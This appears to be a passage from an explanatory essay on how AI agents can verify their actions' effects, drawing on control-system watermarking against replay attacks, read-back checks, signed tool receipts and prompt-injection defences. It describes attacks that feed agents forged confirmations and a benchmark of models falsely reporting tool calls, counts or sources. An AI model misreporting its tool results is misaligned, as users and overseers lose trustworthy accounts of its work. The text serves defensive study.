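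The participant should also toss a coin at each cue to decide whether to withhold the imagery. Someone who withholds it only when tired, or only late in the session, may mistake some other change for an effect of the imagery. The student in van Acken's pilot who nearly dozed off had run a rough version of this test by accident.

An AI agent can't withhold an action as a test when doing so would cause harm, such as leaving the rent unpaid, but it can often vary an action harmlessly. For example, it can ask a save tool to write to a folder that does not exist. A working tool should return an error, while a stub that always reports success will return "saved".

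This kind of test shows only that the feedback depends on the command. A test copy of a bank will pass, because its balance falls when the agent orders a payment and stays the same otherwise. The simulated pole would also pass, because its motion depends on what the agent does, including whether it acts at all.

### Adding a private mark to the action

Control engineers have studied a similar problem, the replay attack, in which an attacker records a plant's normal sensor readings and plays them back to the operators while interfering with the plant. Sinopoli, in *TRUST Security Seminar*, compares this to intruders replaying a recorded security video. The Stuxnet malware relied partly on a replay attack to hide its sabotage of uranium centrifuges in Iran, according to Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*.

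A recording is hard to detect because it has the same statistics as live readings. In *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, Liu, Mo and Johansson describe when an ordinary alarm based on prediction errors will fail. In some systems, the gap between the controller's estimates and the recording keeps growing until the alarm goes off. In others, the gap disappears, and the alarm then goes off no more often than in normal operation.

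In 2009, Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed adding a small random disturbance to the command, which engineers now call a physical watermark:

u = u* + m

Here u* is the command that would control the system best, and m is a random number that averages zero and that only the controller knows. Live readings contain traces of the current marks, while a recording contains traces of old ones. To look for the current marks, the controller can calculate

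c = (1/N) Σ mₖeₖ

where N is the number of readings, mₖ is the mark for reading k, and eₖ is the difference between that reading and a prediction that ignores the mark. Suppose m is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each mark moves the reading up or down by an amount b. Then c averages b if the feedback is live and zero if it is a recording. If the other errors in the readings are independent, with a standard deviation of σ, c varies by chance with a standard deviation of about σ/√N.

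For example, a heating controller might nudge its setting up or down at random, moving the temperature by 0.1 degrees while other disturbances move it by about 0.5 degrees. After 100 readings, c has a standard deviation of about 0.05 degrees, so its expected value of 0.1 is two standard deviations from zero. After 400 readings it is four, enough to distinguish a live display from yesterday's log. Weerakkody and colleagues describe a more general test, in which the controller runs a simulation with the same random nudges and checks whether its output correlates with the readings it receives.

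The mark makes control worse, since u* was already the best command. Engineers often measure performance by adding squared deviations from the target to the squared effort of the controls, where a lower sum is better. Liu and colleagues show that the increase in this sum and the average rise in the alarm's statistic during a replay are both proportional to the variance of the mark. Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014), in *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems*, accept some loss of control performance to improve detection as much as possible. In a simulation of four connected water tanks, Weerakkody and colleagues exposed a replay with a mark that raised the sum by 30%, at a false alarm rate of 5%. These calculations are exact only for linear systems, and *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) develops a method for designing marks for other systems.

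A mark can also be made by omitting commands at random, so that the action is sometimes withheld. *A Bernoulli-Gaussian Physical Watermark for Detecting Integrity Attacks in Control Systems* (2017) combines random omissions with added noise. Liu and colleagues report that omissions can detect attacks better than noise alone.

Watermarking fails if the attacker can read the commands and knows how the system behaves, because the attacker can then simulate readings that contain the right marks. It can also fail if the marks are predictable. Weerakkody and colleagues describe how an insider could work out past marks from old commands and readings, use them to recover the settings of a simple random-number generator, and predict every later mark.

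### A mark in a file

Software agents can use a similar mark with almost no effort. For example, an agent could take a random 20-bit number, such as 734,201, from a random-number generator and write it on the last line of a sales summary, then request the last line of the file without mentioning the number. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible numbers, so a reply produced without access to the number will match it about once in a million attempts. A stub that always returns "saved" will fail the test, and so will a recording of yesterday's replies.

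The agent should not make up the number itself. Llama tends to keep choosing the same topic, which suggests that a language model's "random" choices may be easy to predict. The agent should also use a new number each time, since a recording may contain an old one.

If an agent ends a file with the number 734201 and the save tool replies "saved, last line 734201", the reply shows only that the tool read its input, because the call contained the number. A faulty storage program might also keep the file in temporary memory, return the correct last line on request, and lose the file when the computer restarts. A better check is to have a program that never received the original call read the file directly from the disk. Even then, a correct last line does not show that the rest of the file is intact, so the agent should also compare the full contents with what it meant to write.

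### Reading back through another channel

Checking an action's effect by a fresh observation is called read-back. How much a read-back adds depends on how it could go wrong, and Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds after the message = odds before × P(message | action worked) / P(message | action failed)

Suppose 90% of an agent's attempts to save a file work, so the odds that an attempt worked are 9 to 1 before the agent sees any message. If the tool returns "saved" whether or not the attempt worked, the probability of that message is 1 in both cases, and the ratio of the two probabilities is also 1. The odds therefore stay at 9 to 1, however often the tool repeats the message.

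Suppose the agent uses a separate program to list the folder's contents. The program lists the file 99% of the time if it exists and 1% of the time if it does not, perhaps because the list is out of date. If the file appears, the ratio is 0.99/0.01 = 99, and the odds rise to 891 to 1, or about 99.9%. If the file does not appear, the ratio is 0.01/0.99, and the odds fall to 1 to 11. The agent should then conclude that the save probably failed, even though the tool returned "saved".

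This calculation assumes that the listing program's errors are independent of the save tool's. If the program reads the save tool's log, it will list the file whenever the tool has returned "saved". The second message then adds nothing to the first, and its ratio is 1. For the same reason, searching again did not help in the false-search experiment.

The landlord's account would give the most independent evidence that the rent was paid. The tenant's bank could have recorded a payment that never arrived, and a test copy of that bank would show the payment too. The landlord's confirmation that the money has arrived would rule out both possibilities. An agent that checks too early may find nothing, as happened with the queued payments, so until the longest possible delay has passed, a missing payment is weaker evidence of failure than a confirmed payment is of success.

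### Signed receipts

An agent can also keep proof of what it received. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the software that runs the agent makes a receipt for each tool call and signs it with a secret key that the language model never sees. The receipt contains the tool's name, the time, short digital fingerprints of the input and output, and facts from the output, such as the number of emails found. The software then compares the model's answer with the receipts. If the model reports five emails and the receipt records three, the software flags the claim.

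Basu tested the system on 1,800 written scenarios in four languages, 1,200 of which contained a deliberately inserted false claim. It detected 91% of the false claims and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean scenarios, adding about 12 milliseconds per answer. The best of the other methods, a classifier that judged features of the answer, detected 68% and wrongly flagged 10%. The detection rate varied with the type of claim:

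| Type of false claim | Detected with receipts |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never took place | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had found something | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact from the tool's output | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a tool's output | 82.3% |
| A web source the agent never opened | 78.4% |

The benchmark contained equal numbers of each type, and these rates average 87%, which does not quite match the overall figure of 91%. The scenarios were artificial, and a model's natural errors may be subtler. To check for invented web sources, the system fetched the cited page again, a form of read-back. This check was the least successful, partly because websites can block such requests or change their pages.

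Receipts are useful when the model misreports what a tool returned. They would also help if someone altered a command in the transcript, because it would no longer match the fingerprint of the original input. But a receipt shows only that the software received a message from the tool, and that message may be false. If the stub returns "saved", the software will sign a valid receipt for it whether or not the file exists. The receipt is equally likely in both cases, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Basu explicitly leaves compromised tools outside the system's scope. Of the claims the system labelled "fully verified", 98.7% were correct, and most of the remaining errors came from tools whose output was wrong.

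### When someone sees the action and controls every return

Suppose malicious software sits between an agent and all of its tools. The agent orders a rent payment with a random reference number. The software sends nothing to the bank, but returns "completed" and a false bank statement showing the correct reference. If the agent withholds a payment, the next statement shows no payment. If the agent asks the landlord whether the rent arrived, the same software intercepts the request and returns a false confirmation. The receipts are also valid, because they accurately record the false replies.

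This is the situation in the perfect illusory attack. Varying the action and marking it both fail because the attacker sees what the agent did and can produce a matching reply. Reading back fails because no channel is independent of the attacker, so even a more intelligent agent would have no additional evidence.

The agent can escape this deception only with a channel or a secret that the attacker does not control. For example, the landlord's bank could sign its confirmation together with the agent's random reference number, using a key that the malicious software does not have. The software could not then forge a confirmation or reuse an old one. It could still block the real one, in which case the agent would know that it had no confirmation but not whether the money had arrived. This works only if the agent has a trustworthy way to check the signature that the software cannot interfere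 with.

A signature does not make the signed information true. The bank may have made a mistake, or someone may have manipulated what a sensor measures. Weerakkody and colleagues point out that someone can hold a heat source next to a temperature sensor, and that encrypting or signing the misleading reading does not correct it.

One proposed defence adds components to the plant whose behaviour keeps changing according to a secret sequence. An attacker who reads and alters every command and sensor signal, but does not know the sequence, cannot work out what the extra sensors should show. In a water-tank simulation, an attacker who knew the sequence could add 5 volts to the pumps' input without being detected, but one who did not know it was detected even at 0.2 volts. The equivalent in software would be a trusted program that runs beside the real bank account and shares a secret with the agent.

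Most published defences for AI agents address a different danger, prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, describe a defence that checks where the values in each tool call came from and whether the call fits the user's request. It blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs. They explicitly assume that retrieved content reaches the agent unaltered, and exclude attacks that alter it in transit.

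In *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that most defences also assume that the tools are trustworthy. They review six general defences, including CaMeL, Progent and TaskShield, and find that none checks whether a tool does what it is supposed to do. CaMeL, for example, prevents untrusted data from changing which tools the agent calls, but assumes that those tools work as described. Qu and colleagues are mainly concerned with tools that secretly do harm, such as stealing passwords, but a tool that does nothing and returns "completed" would get past the same defences. Agent-Sentry can block only tool calls, so it would not stop the agent from reading that message and telling its user that the rent was paid.
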